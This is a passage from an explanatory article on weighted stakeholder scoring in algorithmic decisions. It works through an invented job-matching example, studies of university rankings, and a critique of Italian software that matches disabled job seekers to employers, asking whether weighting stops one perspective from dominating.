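# Weighted scoring of stakeholders' objectives in algorithmic decisions, and whether it stops one perspective dominating

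## How a weighted stakeholder score works

A weighted stakeholder score is a single number for ranking options when the people with an interest in a decision want different things from it. The designers list the objectives, rate every option on each one, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the products. The option with the highest total ranks first. Transplant services use these scores to rank patients for donor organs, food charities use them to choose where to send donations, and employment offices use them to match people to vacancies. Operational researchers, who developed much of the method, call the wider family of techniques multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA).

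Designers sometimes present weighted scoring as a way to stop any one party from dominating. Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2025), in *A Production-Ready Machine Learning System for Inclusive Employment*, describe software that suggests employers to disabled job seekers in northern Italy. They found that employment centres wanted efficiency, job seekers valued personal choice, employers looked for a skills match, and advocates pressed for flexibility over accommodations, the adjustments an employer makes for a disabled worker. The developers used weighted scoring to address these tensions, "ensuring no single perspective dominated the system's decisions". Whether weighting can ensure this depends on details that the term "weighted scoring" doesn't specify. An invented case with the same four objectives shows most of them.

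### Stakeholders, criteria and rating scales

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the decision affects, or who runs the system. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) classifies the stakeholders of recommender systems, the software that picks songs, books or job adverts for people. They include the person who receives the recommendation, the provider of the item and the organisation that runs the platform. They also include people affected less directly, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when the software picks a singer's recording, or children who are given the books it recommended to their teacher. An agency that polices discrimination in hiring is a stakeholder too, because the operator of a job-matching system must meet its requirements even though the agency doesn't use the system. For job matching, *From Skill Extraction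 to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) names job seekers, recruiters, companies and regulators, each with its own idea of fairness. Candidates want equitable exposure, recruiters want relevant matches, and regulators may require proportional representation of protected groups.

Somebody has to turn what stakeholders want into criteria before it can enter a formula. A criterion is one objective on which every option gets a score. This step loses some of what stakeholders want. In a music-streaming illustration by Burke and colleagues, for example, the listener's goals are enjoyment, wellbeing and personal development, but the measures are ratings, reviews, music knowledge and sharing.

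Each criterion then needs a rating scale, which is a rule for turning a fact about an option into points. Equal improvements need not earn equal points. In an example from the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), raising a crisis response centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because the stakeholders see diminishing returns. The designers must also decide where the scale begins and ends. On a global scale, they fix the ends without looking at the options. On a local scale, the worst option being considered gets 0 and the best gets 100.

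Suppose an employment centre has three vacancies for one job seeker and scores each vacancy from 0 to 100 on four criteria. One criterion, efficiency, measures how quickly and cheaply the centre can fill the post. The designers publish a percentage for each criterion, called its stated weight, which here is 25%.

| Job | Efficiency | Personal choice | Skills match | Accommodation flexibility | Total |
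|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 63.75 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 58.75 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 56.25 |

### The weighted sum, and what a weight means

The total is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the option's points on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on through all n criteria. The weights add up to 1. For job A, the sum is 0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 55 = 63.75, and A comes first.

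Yet C has the best score on three of the four criteria. The final order, A then B then C, matches the order on efficiency and reverses the order on the other three. This happens because the efficiency scores are more spread out. A leads C by 70 points on efficiency, which adds 17.5 points to A's lead in the total at a weight of 25%. C leads A by 20, 10 and 10 points on the other criteria, which together offset only 10 points at the same weight. Criteria with equal stated weights can therefore have very unequal influence, meaning how much each one determines the final ranking.

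Suppose the centre now switches to a local scale. For each criterion, it subtracts the lowest score from every job's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and multiplies by 100.

| Job | Efficiency | Personal choice | Skills match | Accommodation flexibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 42.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48.2 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

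The ranking reverses, although nobody has changed a weight or learned anything new about a job. The rescaling has the same effect as keeping the original points and changing the weights to roughly 5% for efficiency, 19% for personal choice and 38% each for the other two. A weight of 25% therefore has a definite meaning only in combination with the scale it multiplies.

Britain's Government Analysis Function says inexperienced practitioners commonly make the mistake of asking people how important a criterion sounds, and it rejects the resulting weights as invalid. It requires swing weighting instead, in which stakeholders judge how much the difference between the worst and best levels on each criterion matters. A companion guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family choosing a car. They care a great deal about safety,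 but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate the options. The Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), permits multi-criteria decision analysis with swing weighting for narrowing a long list of options. It recommends against simple "weighting and scoring" on the grounds that it lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency.

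For the vacancies, the swing question is whether moving from 20 to 90 on efficiency matters as much as moving from 50 to 70 on personal choice. If it does, and the other two swings matter equally as well, the rescaled points should get equal weights and C should win. The first table instead implied, without anyone having decided it, that the efficiency swing matters three and a half times as much as the swing in personal choice and seven times as much as either of the others.

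Another weakness of local scales is that their ends depend on which options are listed. If we add a job E to the three vacancies, scoring 20 on efficiency and 0 on everything else, it stretches three of the four scales down to zero. The gaps between A and C on those criteria shrink, and the rescaled totals become 85.4 for A, 78.4 for B and 75 for C. Adding E puts A back on top, even though nobody would take E. Critics raise a similar complaint about the pairwise comparison method (the analytic hierarchy process, or AHP), which derives weights from people's answers about which of two criteria matters more. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), an earlier British manual, reports that adding an option to an AHP exercise can reverse the order of two unrelated options.

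Participants in a workshop about a single decision can reconsider their weights when the list of options changes. When software ranks thousands of cases using fixed percentage weights, there is no similar point at which to reconsider them. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests fixed scales for options that arrive one after another.

Even with sound scales, small changes can reverse a close result. The worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* has four options and weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%. Option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5, but changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10% puts C ahead by half a point. The example also mistakenly gives option C's score on the first criterion as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. The reversal depends on the higher score, since with 40, A would still lead by 82.5 to 75 under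 the new weights.

### Weights on criteria and votes for groups

A weight of 25% on personal choice does not give job seekers a quarter of the votes. Suppose the centre, the job seeker, the employer and an advocate each vote for the job that scores highest on their own criterion. C wins by three votes to one. The parties, the jobs and the equal shares are the same as in the first table, and the result is the opposite, because a vote registers only which job a party puts first while the sum also registers by how many points. The share of votes a group holds is its voting weight. (Even that is an unreliable guide to how often the group can change a result.)

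One system often uses both kinds of weight, because somebody has to choose the weights on the criteria and may do so by vote or by committee. The Government Analysis Function separates "decision stakeholders", whose preferences enter the model, from the remaining stakeholders, who help to describe the problem and affect the result only through the first group. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes a procedure in which all participants write down a weight without discussion, those with extreme numbers explain their reasons, and after a general debate a subset of the group, often its most senior members, decides the final weight. An employer with no criterion of its own in the formula could therefore help to set the weight on job seekers' personal choice, while job seekers have no say in it.

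### Compensation and floors

A different fourth vacancy, job D, is now added to the original scores. It gets 100 on efficiency, 60 on personal choice, 90 on skills match and 0 on accommodation flexibility. It totals 62.5 and comes second, 1.25 points behind A. If A's employer fills the post, D becomes the top recommendation for a disabled job seeker, although it offers no accommodation.

This result comes from compensation, which means that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Job D scores 55 points lower than job A on accommodation but a total of 50 points higher on the other three criteria. The Department for Communities and Local Government says that most public decisions allow such trade-offs, but that some may not, perhaps where ethical issues are central.

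A heavier weight makes a bad score lower the total by more, but high scores elsewhere can still make up for it unless the weight is so large that little else counts. If accommodation flexibility had a weight of 32% and the other three shared the rest equally, D would drop to last place. But a job that scored 0 on accommodation and 100 on everything else would still total 68 and beat all the others.

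The direct remedy is a floor, a minimum score on one criterion that high scores on the others cannot make up for. With a floor of 50 on accommodation flexibility, D drops out before the scores are added up. British guidance offers several versions. The Government Analysis Function lets practitioners set absolute minimums and screen out options that fall below them. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests placing the zero of a fixed scale at the lowest acceptable value, so that anything lower fails. Under *The Green Book*, an option that does not meet a proposal's "critical success factors" does not reach the shortlist.

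Floors are blunt, though, because a floor of 50 rejects a job that scores 49 but keeps one that scores 50. A floor of 60 on all four criteria would leave the job seeker with no vacancies. The choice of floor, like the choice of weights, can determine which job wins. A floor of 60 on personal choice eliminates A, while a floor of 50 on efficiency eliminates C.

Another reason to distrust D's total is that adding weighted points is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. Analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, one practical sign that it fails is a stakeholder who will not state a preference and says "it depends". For example, how much efficiency a job seeker would give up for a better skills match depends on whether she can get into the building. If she cannot, D's 90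 points for skills are worth nothing to her, but the formula still counts them in full.

Another limit of the weighted sum is that no set of weights can put Job B first, even though B comes second on every criterion in the original three-job table and is the natural compromise. The average of A's and C's scores (55, 60, 65 and 60) is higher than B's score on efficiency and equal to it on the other criteria. Whatever the weights, the better of A and C must score at least as high as that average, and so at least as high as B. A tie would require a zero weight on efficiency, and in that case C scores higher than B.

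In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tested this effect on two curves of possible compromises between two engineering criteria. On one curve, middling options fall short of a mixture of the extremes, as B does. He tried 99 weightings on that curve, from 0.01 to 0.99, and the choice jumped from one end to the other as the weight changed. Every weighting selected an end of the curve, so even balanced weights gave an extreme result.

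Other formulas can choose the middle option, B. One that Frommann examined judges each option mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. With equal weights on the rescaled points, B wins because it never falls more than about 57 points short on any criterion, while A and C each fall 100 points short on one. On the original points, A and B tie on this measure. Frommann concludes that combining criteria into one number is no "neutral numerical post-processing step".

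### Two senses of domination

In MCDA manuals, one option "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. "No single perspective dominated" can mean two things, both different from this technical sense.

One perspective dominates outcomes when it settles the results almost whatever the others favour. The extreme case is the dictator in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about procedures that combine individual rankings into a collective one. The theorem shows that, except in the very simplest cases, no such procedure meets all the conditions Arrow set. One of those conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, rules out any procedure under which the collective ranking must always agree with the strict preferences of one particular individual. Such a dictator is a fixed person who prevails whatever the others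 want, so being on the winning side of one decision doesn't make someone a dictator.

By that standard, efficiency is not a dictator in the example, because job D has the highest efficiency score and still comes second to A. Among A, B and C, however, efficiency comes close to being one. The other criteria vary by 20, 10 and 10 points, and C leads A by the full range on each. The job seeker, the employer and the advocate therefore favour C as strongly as those ranges allow, but A still wins. When one criterion dominates the outcomes of a weighted score, it usually does so in this looser sense, which depends on the available options as well as the formula.

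The parallel with Arrow's theorem is limited because the theorem concerns rankings, whereas a weighted sum uses points and assumes that people can weigh a point on one criterion against a point on another. Still, another of Arrow's conditions is closely relevant. It requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how individuals compare those two. The locally rescaled score failed a similar test when adding job E reversed the order of A and C.

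In the other sense, one party dominates by controlling the scheme, meaning it can set or change the criteria, scales or weights without the others' consent. This resembles the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a person dominates others by holding power over their choices that those others do not control. The person dominates them even without using that power, so a slave with a kindly master is still dominated.

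Control over the efficiency weight is enough to decide the example. If the other three weights stay equal, A beats C when efficiency carries more than 16% and loses when it carries less. A centre that can set this weight on its own can choose 25% to get A or 15% to get C. It can also change the scales instead of the weights, which fewer people are likely to notice. If the centre chooses 15%, job seekers get the ranking that favours personal choice, but only for as long as the centre wishes. Efficiency can also dominate the outcomes without any party controlling the scheme. This would happen if all four parties agreed on a scheme in which efficiency nearly always prevails and each party can veto any change.

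### Concerns without a criterion

Some stakeholders' concerns do not get even a low weight, because no criterion covers them. Suppose that a relative drives the job seeker to work, and that A is far away while C is nearby. If ease of travel were added as a fifth criterion, scored 0 for A, 50 for B and 100 for C, and all five weights were 20%, the totals would be 51, 57 and 65, and C would win. Without that criterion, the relative's concern has a weight of zero, but the zero does not appear in the published list of percentages, where someone could object to it. Testing the ranking against different weights, which every British guide recommends, will not reveal the omission either, because the test varies only the weights of criteria already included.

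A listed concern can also have no effect on the ranking. If the centre records 60 for personal choice on every vacancy, perhaps because nobody asked the job seeker, the criterion's 25% weight adds the same 15 points to every total.

Anyone assessing a system that allocates things by weighted score needs to know what decides the ranking, who can change it, and what the designers left out. The published percentages alone are not enough to establish any of these. Working out what decides the ranking requires the scores of real options, how widely those scores vary, and any minimum thresholds. Statutes, contracts and committee rules set out who can change the scheme, or the power simply rests with whoever can edit the software's settings. The people being ranked, or those who live with the results, are a better source than the formula for learning what was left out.

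## Stated weights and real influence in university rankings

University rankings are the best-measured case of a gap between stated weights and real influence. Their publishers release the weights and the scores of hundreds of universities, so outsiders can work out how much each criterion mattered. In 2008 the world ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES) weighted the ratio of teachers to students, which was meant to measure teaching, at 20% and a survey of employers at 10%. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, found that the employer survey had more than twice the influence of the teacher-student ratio.

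### Measuring influence

One way to measure influence is to divide up the variation in the totals. The share that belongs to criterion i is

shareᵢ = wᵢ cov(xᵢ, S) / var(S)

Here var(S) is the variance of the totals, the average squared distance from their mean. The covariance, cov(xᵢ, S), is positive when options with high scores on the criterion tend to have high totals, and negative when they tend to have low ones. The criteria's shares add up to 100%.

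For jobs A, B and C in the invented example, each criterion has a stated weight of 25%. The totals have a variance of 9.72 and a covariance with efficiency of 88.9, so efficiency's share of that variance is 0.25 × 88.9 / 9.72, or 229%. Personal choice has a share of -64%, and skills match and accommodation flexibility have -32% each.

A criterion with a negative share still adds points to the totals, but it narrows the gaps that other criteria open between them. If all three jobs scored the same on personal choice, A would lead C by 12.5 points instead of 7.5. Efficiency's share exceeds 100% because efficiency alone would spread the totals more widely than all the criteria do together.

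The formula can also be written as the criterion's weight, times its spread relative to the spread of the totals, times its correlation with the totals. A criterion can therefore gain influence through a larger spread or a stronger correlation, without any change in its weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted at a third. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the totals and the other two for 11% each. (Their 2011 preprint gives a much lower figure for the other two, but its general formula yields 11%.) Standardising the scores so that all three have the same variance removes this imbalance. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, they account for 39% each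 and publications for only 23%, because staff who do well on one of the pair usually do well on the other and gain points on both.

Even when indicators have equal spreads and are uncorrelated, each one's share of influence is proportional to the square of its weight. Under those conditions, the THES weights of 40, 20, 20, 10, 5 and 5% would produce shares of about 63, 16, 16, 4, 1 and 1%. Weight and influence therefore normally differ in a weighted sum, and what matters is the size and direction of the difference.

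### What the tests found

Paruolo and colleagues used a different measure, the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. It is the fraction of the variation in the totals that would disappear, on average, if a criterion were fixed. When the relation between a criterion and the total is a straight line, the ratio equals the square of their correlation. The ratios for related criteria overlap, so they can add up to more than 1. The last column of the table rescales them to add up to 100% for comparison with the stated weights in the 2008 THES ranking.

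| Criterion | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36.5% |
| Survey of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24.3% |
| Teacher-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9.5% |
| Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 | 17.1% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5.4% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7.2% |

The two opinion surveys together had 61% of the rescaled influence against a stated 50%, and the employer survey accounted for all of the excess. Stated weights matched influence somewhat more closely in the Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU), which Shanghai Jiao Tong University produced. Its six criteria had stated weights of either 10 or 20%, but their rescaled influence ranged only from 14 to 19%. These criteria mostly reward research, and their scores rise and fall together.

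The same study covered four indices of countries and found the widest gap between stated weight and influence in one of them, the Sustainable Society Index. That index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" a weight of two-sevenths each. Holding the first fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the variation in the totals, and holding the second fixed less than a tenth. In the 2009 Human Development Index, stated weights ran from 11 to 33%, yet all four criteria had nearly equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 edition, with three equally weighted criteria of similar spread and correlation, showed hardly any gap.

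Soh (2012), in *Profiling universities, not only ranking them*, found that two of the six ARWU criteria, with a combined weight of 30%, predicted 94% of the variation among the top 100 universities in 2010. He rebuilt the ranking from those two criteria and sorted the universities into nine bands. Six of the top ten stayed where they were, but Cambridge, Princeton, Columbia and Chicago each fell two bands. It is fair to call the other four criteria "cosmetic" for the ranking as a whole, but less so for particular universities.

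A newer test covers the QS World University Rankings. QS had supplied the data for the THES ranking and kept the same framework after the two split. In *Unpacking the metrics*, Badiuzzaman (2025) correlated each criterion in the 2025 edition with the overall score for 31 Australian universities. Academic reputation, weighted at 30%, had a correlation of 0.98. Employment outcomes, weighted at only 5%, had a correlation of 0.94, while the faculty-student ratio, weighted at 10%, had one of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

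Employment outcomes have a correlation of 0.93 with academic reputation, so they would track the totals closely even at a weight of zero. Their close match with the totals therefore does not show that they drive the ranking. If their scores are as widely spread as the totals, the share formula gives them, at their 5% weight, just under 5% of the variation. The result for the faculty-student ratio is harder to dismiss, because its correlation with the totals and its share of the variation are both low. On the same assumption about spread, its share would be about 1%. Students who care most about having plenty of teachers have a criterion with twice the weight of employment outcomes, but the Australian order hardly reflects it.

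Another limitation of the correlation ratio is that it can't be negative, so it doesn't show when the final order runs against an objective. In the job example it is about 0.99 for efficiency and 0.96 for personal choice, although the final order is the exact reverse of the order on personal choice. The signed share is more informative about whether a stakeholder's perspective prevails.

In *The Three Global Rankings of Universities*, Dip and Ferro gave each university the weights that most favoured it, within limits, and compared these with the official weights for 2024. Publications stood out in ARWU, industry impact in the Times Higher Education ranking, and internationalisation and sustainability in QS. This shows universities' relative strengths, not what decides their rank. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a joint result among its contributors. *The Importance of Parameters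 in Ranking Functions* (2026) studies how hard they are to compute for rankings, and leaves open whether they match people's intuitions about what contributes to a ranking.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

A weight may not measure influence, but the ratio of two weights is the number of points on one criterion that make up for losing a point on the other. In the 2008 THES ranking, one point on the survey of academics counted as much as eight points on international students. This ratio can't be interpreted without knowing what a point represents on each scale, which depends on the range the scale covers.

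People who set weights rarely think of them this way. In a common procedure called budget allocation, experts distribute 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to the ones they consider more important. In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued that comparing the importance of objectives like this is a mistake unless people know how much of each is at stake. The family choosing among equally safe cars would make this mistake if it gave safety a high weight.

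In swing weighting, participants judge how much it matters to move each criterion from its worst level to its best. They imagine an option at the worst level on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. They then rate the other swings relative to it and divide each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get the weights.

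Suppose an advocate is comparing jobs A, B and C. She gives 100 points to the swing from 50 to 70 on personal choice, 80 each to the swings in skills match and accommodation flexibility, and 60 to the swing from 20 to 90 on efficiency. These points convert to weights of 31, 25, 25 and 19%. When each criterion is scored from 0 for the worst job to 100 for the best, C beats A by 81 to 19. A is the best job on efficiency and the worst on everything else, so it can beat C only if the efficiency swing is worth more than the other three swings combined. The original weights of 25% each had implied that the efficiency swing was worth 64% of the total and the other three 36%.

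Swing weights don't equalise influence, and they aren't meant to. If all four swings are worth the same, C wins, and the shares of variation are -50% for efficiency and 50% for each of the others. Efficiency loses because three considerations of equal worth all point the other way, which is reasonable if the three are separate. If they are one consideration under three names, the formula counts it three times, and asking about swings won't reveal the error unless someone notices the overlap. In Badiuzzaman's Australian data, academic reputation and employer reputation have a correlation of 0.98, which is at least a reason to suspect that they are one consideration.

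### Adjusting the weights until influence matches

Designers of a ranking can adjust the weights to give each criterion the influence they intended, but some weights may have to be negative. Paruolo and colleagues showed this by assuming a straight-line relation between each criterion and the total. For any intended ratios of influence, they found that exactly one set of weights adds up to 1 and produces those ratios. That set included negative weights for both university rankings and for two of the three country indices they tested. A negative weight would lower a university's score when it improved on a criterion, which would be hard for a publisher to defend.

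The one exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which had the largest gap. Cutting the weight of "sustainable use of resources" to 16% and raising that of "sustainable world" to 41%, with smaller changes elsewhere, would have given both the intended influence. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to whether changing the weights can close it.

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) tried the remedy on three more indices, none of them about universities. Their method also handles curved relations. One of the indices, the Resource Governance Index, rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and minerals. Its designers wanted reporting practices to count for 40% and the other three criteria for 20% each, but reporting practices had only 30% of the influence. Hitting the target required a weight of 130% on reporting practices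 and -46% on safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices and almost none to the other three. This raised the influence of reporting practices to 37% and moved South Africa down 31 places.

In the Good Country Index, which rates 125 countries on their contribution to the rest of the world, seven criteria each had a weight of about 14%. But international peace and security had under 2% of the influence, because countries that did well on it tended to do badly on the other six. The best non-negative weights raised its influence only to 5.5%. Adjusting the weights did succeed for the Water Retention Index, which rates how well nearly 4,800 European river basins hold water. Its five criteria started with equal weights and between 10 and 31% of the influence, and modest changes to the weights brought them all to 20%. The criteria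 were only weakly correlated, so changing the weight of one had little effect on the influence of the others.

Standardising the scores first is simpler, but it corrects only for their unequal spread and, as the dean found, leaves the correlations between them unchanged. *Nominal versus Attained Weights in Universitas 21 Ranking* (2014), on a ranking of national higher education systems, reports that the discrepancy disappeared after standardisation, as judged by a multiple regression. But regressing a total on the scores that compose it is bound to recover the weights used to calculate it, whether or not a discrepancy remains.

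The three jobs show another problem with the remedy. Positive weights of about 14.6% on efficiency, 17.1% on personal choice and 34.2% on each of the other two give every criterion exactly a quarter of the variation, as intended. But the totals are now 61.0 for A, 60.3 for B and 61.0 for C, with C ahead of A by about a twentieth of a point. When criteria pull in opposite directions, giving them equal influence can make them cancel out, so that a trivial error in a score decides who gets the job.

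### Why influence changes with the pool

Any match between weight and influence also holds only for the pool of options being scored, because the covariances and variances in the formula change with the pool. ARWU gives 20% to the number of articles in the main citation indexes. Across the 503 universities that Paruolo and colleagues analysed for 2008, the squared correlation between this criterion and the total was 0.63. Among the top 100 in 2010, with the same weights, it was 0.37 in Soh's figures. The datasets are two years apart, but the narrower pool is a likely reason for much of the drop, since among the top 100 the number of articles had almost no relation to the number of Nobel and Fields laureates on the staff, which also has a weight of 20%.

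Adding a single vacancy produces the same effect in the job example. Job D is the highly efficient post with no accommodation for a disabled worker. Adding it to the original list, with every weight still at 25%, raises the share of skills match from -32% to 12% and lowers that of accommodation flexibility from -32% to -119%.

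## Matching disabled job seekers to jobs

The four objectives in the invented job example came from real software, which Kuznetsov and colleagues built with the public employment centre of Villafranca di Verona. They have published its weights, code and synthetic data, but no scores or placements of real job seekers. So outsiders can't measure how much each criterion influences real recommendations, though they can for university rankings. They can still check which objectives became criteria and who chose the weights.

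### The quota and manual matching

Italy's Law 68 of 1999 requires an employer with about 15 to 35 staff to hire one disabled worker, and one with 36 to 50 to hire two. At larger employers, disabled workers must make up 7% of the workforce. Employers that fall short face penalties.

Public employment centres help fill these places. A job seeker registers at her local centre, where a case manager assesses her skills and an account manager looks for openings among employers. A medical commission certifies her disability and specifies the kinds of work she must not do, which the centre calls exclusions. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, staff spend 30 to 60 minutes on each candidate and often miss possible matches because they lack time.

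A quota gives an employer a reason to hire a disabled worker, but not necessarily to find her a suitable job. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that official employment figures may reflect compliance with quotas more than real integration at work. Taricone and Raciti (2025), in *L'inclusione lavorativa delle persone con disabilità*, compare the Italian system with those of Spain, France, Germany and Ireland. They suggest that strict rules may work best alongside dedicated funding, local services and flexible solutions.

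### How the software scores a match

The software ranks companies for each candidate on four criteria.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Filter that staff can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 35% | Minimum score |
| Distance | 25% | Maximum of 5 to 50 km |
| Attitude (employment readiness) | 20% | Minimum score |
| Company factors | 15% | None |

The weights add up to 95%, and Kuznetsov and colleagues don't explain the missing 5%.

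The software scores compatibility by comparing the text of a candidate's exclusions with the company's description and requirements. It uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones. The developers call the result semantic compatibility, but the method relies on shared words, so it can miss a conflict that the two texts express differently. For example, an exclusion for lifting heavy loads might share no words with a removals firm's description.

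The software measures distance by converting addresses into coordinates and calculating the straight line between them. The design sessions had shown that a nearby job is sometimes better than one that matches the person's skills more closely. But straight-line distance is only a rough guide to travel, because it doesn't show whether a wheelchair user can reach the job by bus.

Employers with a strong record of including disabled workers score higher on company factors. These factors have a weight of 15%, so a perfect record adds at most 15 points out of 100. A company with a perfect record and scores of 75 on both compatibility and distance would tie with a company that has no such record but scores 100 on both.

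The attitude score, which is supposed to predict success in employment, describes the job seeker, not the company. When the software ranks companies for one person, the score adds the same points to every company's total, so it doesn't affect their order despite its stated weight of 20%. It can still determine whether she gets any recommendations, because staff can set a minimum. If a centre used the totals to choose among several candidates for one vacancy, the score would also affect the candidates' order. Kuznetsov and colleagues don't explain who rates a job seeker's attitude or whether she can challenge the rating.

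The three filters work as floors (or, for distance, a ceiling), and staff can change them at any time without restarting the software.

### Who set the weights

The developers held workshops with the centre's coordinator and his team, and interviewed specialists from a local service that supports disabled people in work. Staff reviewed mock-ups and sample matches and tried the software in demonstrations. They wanted to be able to override its recommendations and insisted that human judgement guide the final decision. Kuznetsov and colleagues say they based the weights for compatibility, distance and attitude on the professionals' advice.

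They do not mention any disabled job seeker, employer or advocate helping to set the weights. They acknowledge that their input came "mainly from employment professionals" and that direct feedback from job seekers and employers could make the system more inclusive. In their stakeholder analysis, they found that professionals had the most influence over whether centres adopted the system, while job seekers often had less control over its design.

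The centre's staff therefore have much of the control over the scheme. They advised on the weights, adjust the filters, and can overrule the result. That may be reasonable because they know the local employers and are responsible for the service, but weighting did not spread this control among the other stakeholders.

### What the F1 score of 90.1% measures

Besides the weighted formula, the developers trained seven machine-learning models to predict whether a candidate and a company match. They don't set out exactly how these predictions combine with the weighted score. The best model has an F1 score of 90.1%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's predicted matches that are correct, with recall, the share of all true matches that the model finds:

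F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This model has 82.1% precision and 99.9% recall. The meaning of these figures depends on what counts as a true match, and nobody had observed any real placements.

To make the dataset for *Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching*, Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2026) combined 1,000 candidate profiles with 500 company records to get 500,000 pairs. They call these records authentic in one passage and synthetic in another, but in either case they simulated the disability types and the outcomes. They scored each pair with their own formula, which gave 40% of the weight to compatibility, 30% to attitude, 20% to distance and 10% to organisational factors. A pair that scored above 0.6 became a "match" with a probability proportional to its score.

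The F1 score therefore measures how well a model recovers the results of the developers' own formula. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in the 2026 paper. As a partial check, they moved the cut-off by 0.1 in each direction, and F1 fell by only 0.02 to 0.03. But the labels still came from the formula, and the developers agree that the real test will be the pilot that was just starting at the employment centres.

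The two papers report the same F1 score and training time for the best model, so they probably used the same labels. If so, the model learned from labels that put attitude above distance, whereas the professionals recommended the reverse. The difference matters most to people with low attitude scores. These scores run from 0.3 to 1, and a candidate with 0.3 needs 73% of the points available on the other criteria to pass the cut-off, while a candidate with 1 needs only 43%.

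Even at recovering the labels, the model does only slightly better than a program that answers "match" every time. The 2026 paper gives the share of matches in the data as 17%, but its precision, recall and accuracy figures are possible only if about 78% of the test pairs were matches. With that share, the program would have an F1 score of about 88%, compared with the model's 90.1%. The model correctly rejected only about 22% of the pairs that were not matches. The 2025 paper claims "90%+ accuracy", but the model classified 82.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the program.

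Another statistic, ROC-AUC, is more informative about ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen match higher than a randomly chosen non-match. The model achieved 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model could be expected to reach 100%, because the developers built randomness into the labels.

This evidence does not show that the software finds people good jobs. Staff compared its suggestions with manual matches, but the developers do not report how often the two agreed. The rise in the placement rate from 35% to 45% is a projection, and the developers have no data on whether people stay in their jobs. By contrast, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, judged their matching system by employment. The developers of the software for disabled job seekers describe continuous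 monitoring for bias in their 2025 paper, but concede in their 2026 paper that there has been no formal audit of fairness between groups.

### What happened to the four objectives

Of the four objectives that weighted scoring was meant to balance, only skills match has a criterion close to its own.

| Objective | Who wanted it | In the weighted score | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Employment centres | No criterion | None |
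| Personal choice | Job seekers | No criterion | None |
| Skills match | Employers | Compatibility, 35% | Minimum compatibility |
| Accommodation flexibility | Advocates | Indirectly, in company factors, 15% | None |

Efficiency doesn't need a weight, because the software would save the centre time whatever weights the formula used. Kuznetsov and colleagues estimate the new time per candidate at under 5 minutes in one place and 8 to 15 minutes in another. They project that a medium-sized centre could process 80 candidates a week instead of 50.

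Personal choice has no such advantage. The candidate profile covers residence, education, disability type, attitude, experience and exclusions, but not the work a person would like to do. The developers list location, job quality and career growth among job seekers' concerns. The distance criterion partly covers location, but it has the same weight even for someone who would happily travel an hour. No criterion covers job quality or career growth. Some proposals for placing refugees protect choice with a constraint, but this system does not. A case manager can still ask job seekers what they want and override the ranking, but their choice then depends on the case manager.

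Accommodation has only an indirect role. The specification calls for records of the adjustments candidates need and those companies can offer, but the published criteria don't include a comparison of the two. A good inclusion record is general evidence about an employer, but doesn't show whether that employer will change a particular job for a particular person.

The claim that no single perspective dominated is therefore hard to support. Without real scores, nobody can show that the centre's perspective dominates the outcomes, but a weighted sum that leaves out personal choice can't balance it against the other objectives. The developers list replacing the single score with several separately optimised objectives as future work.

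### What people at a Danish job portal wanted

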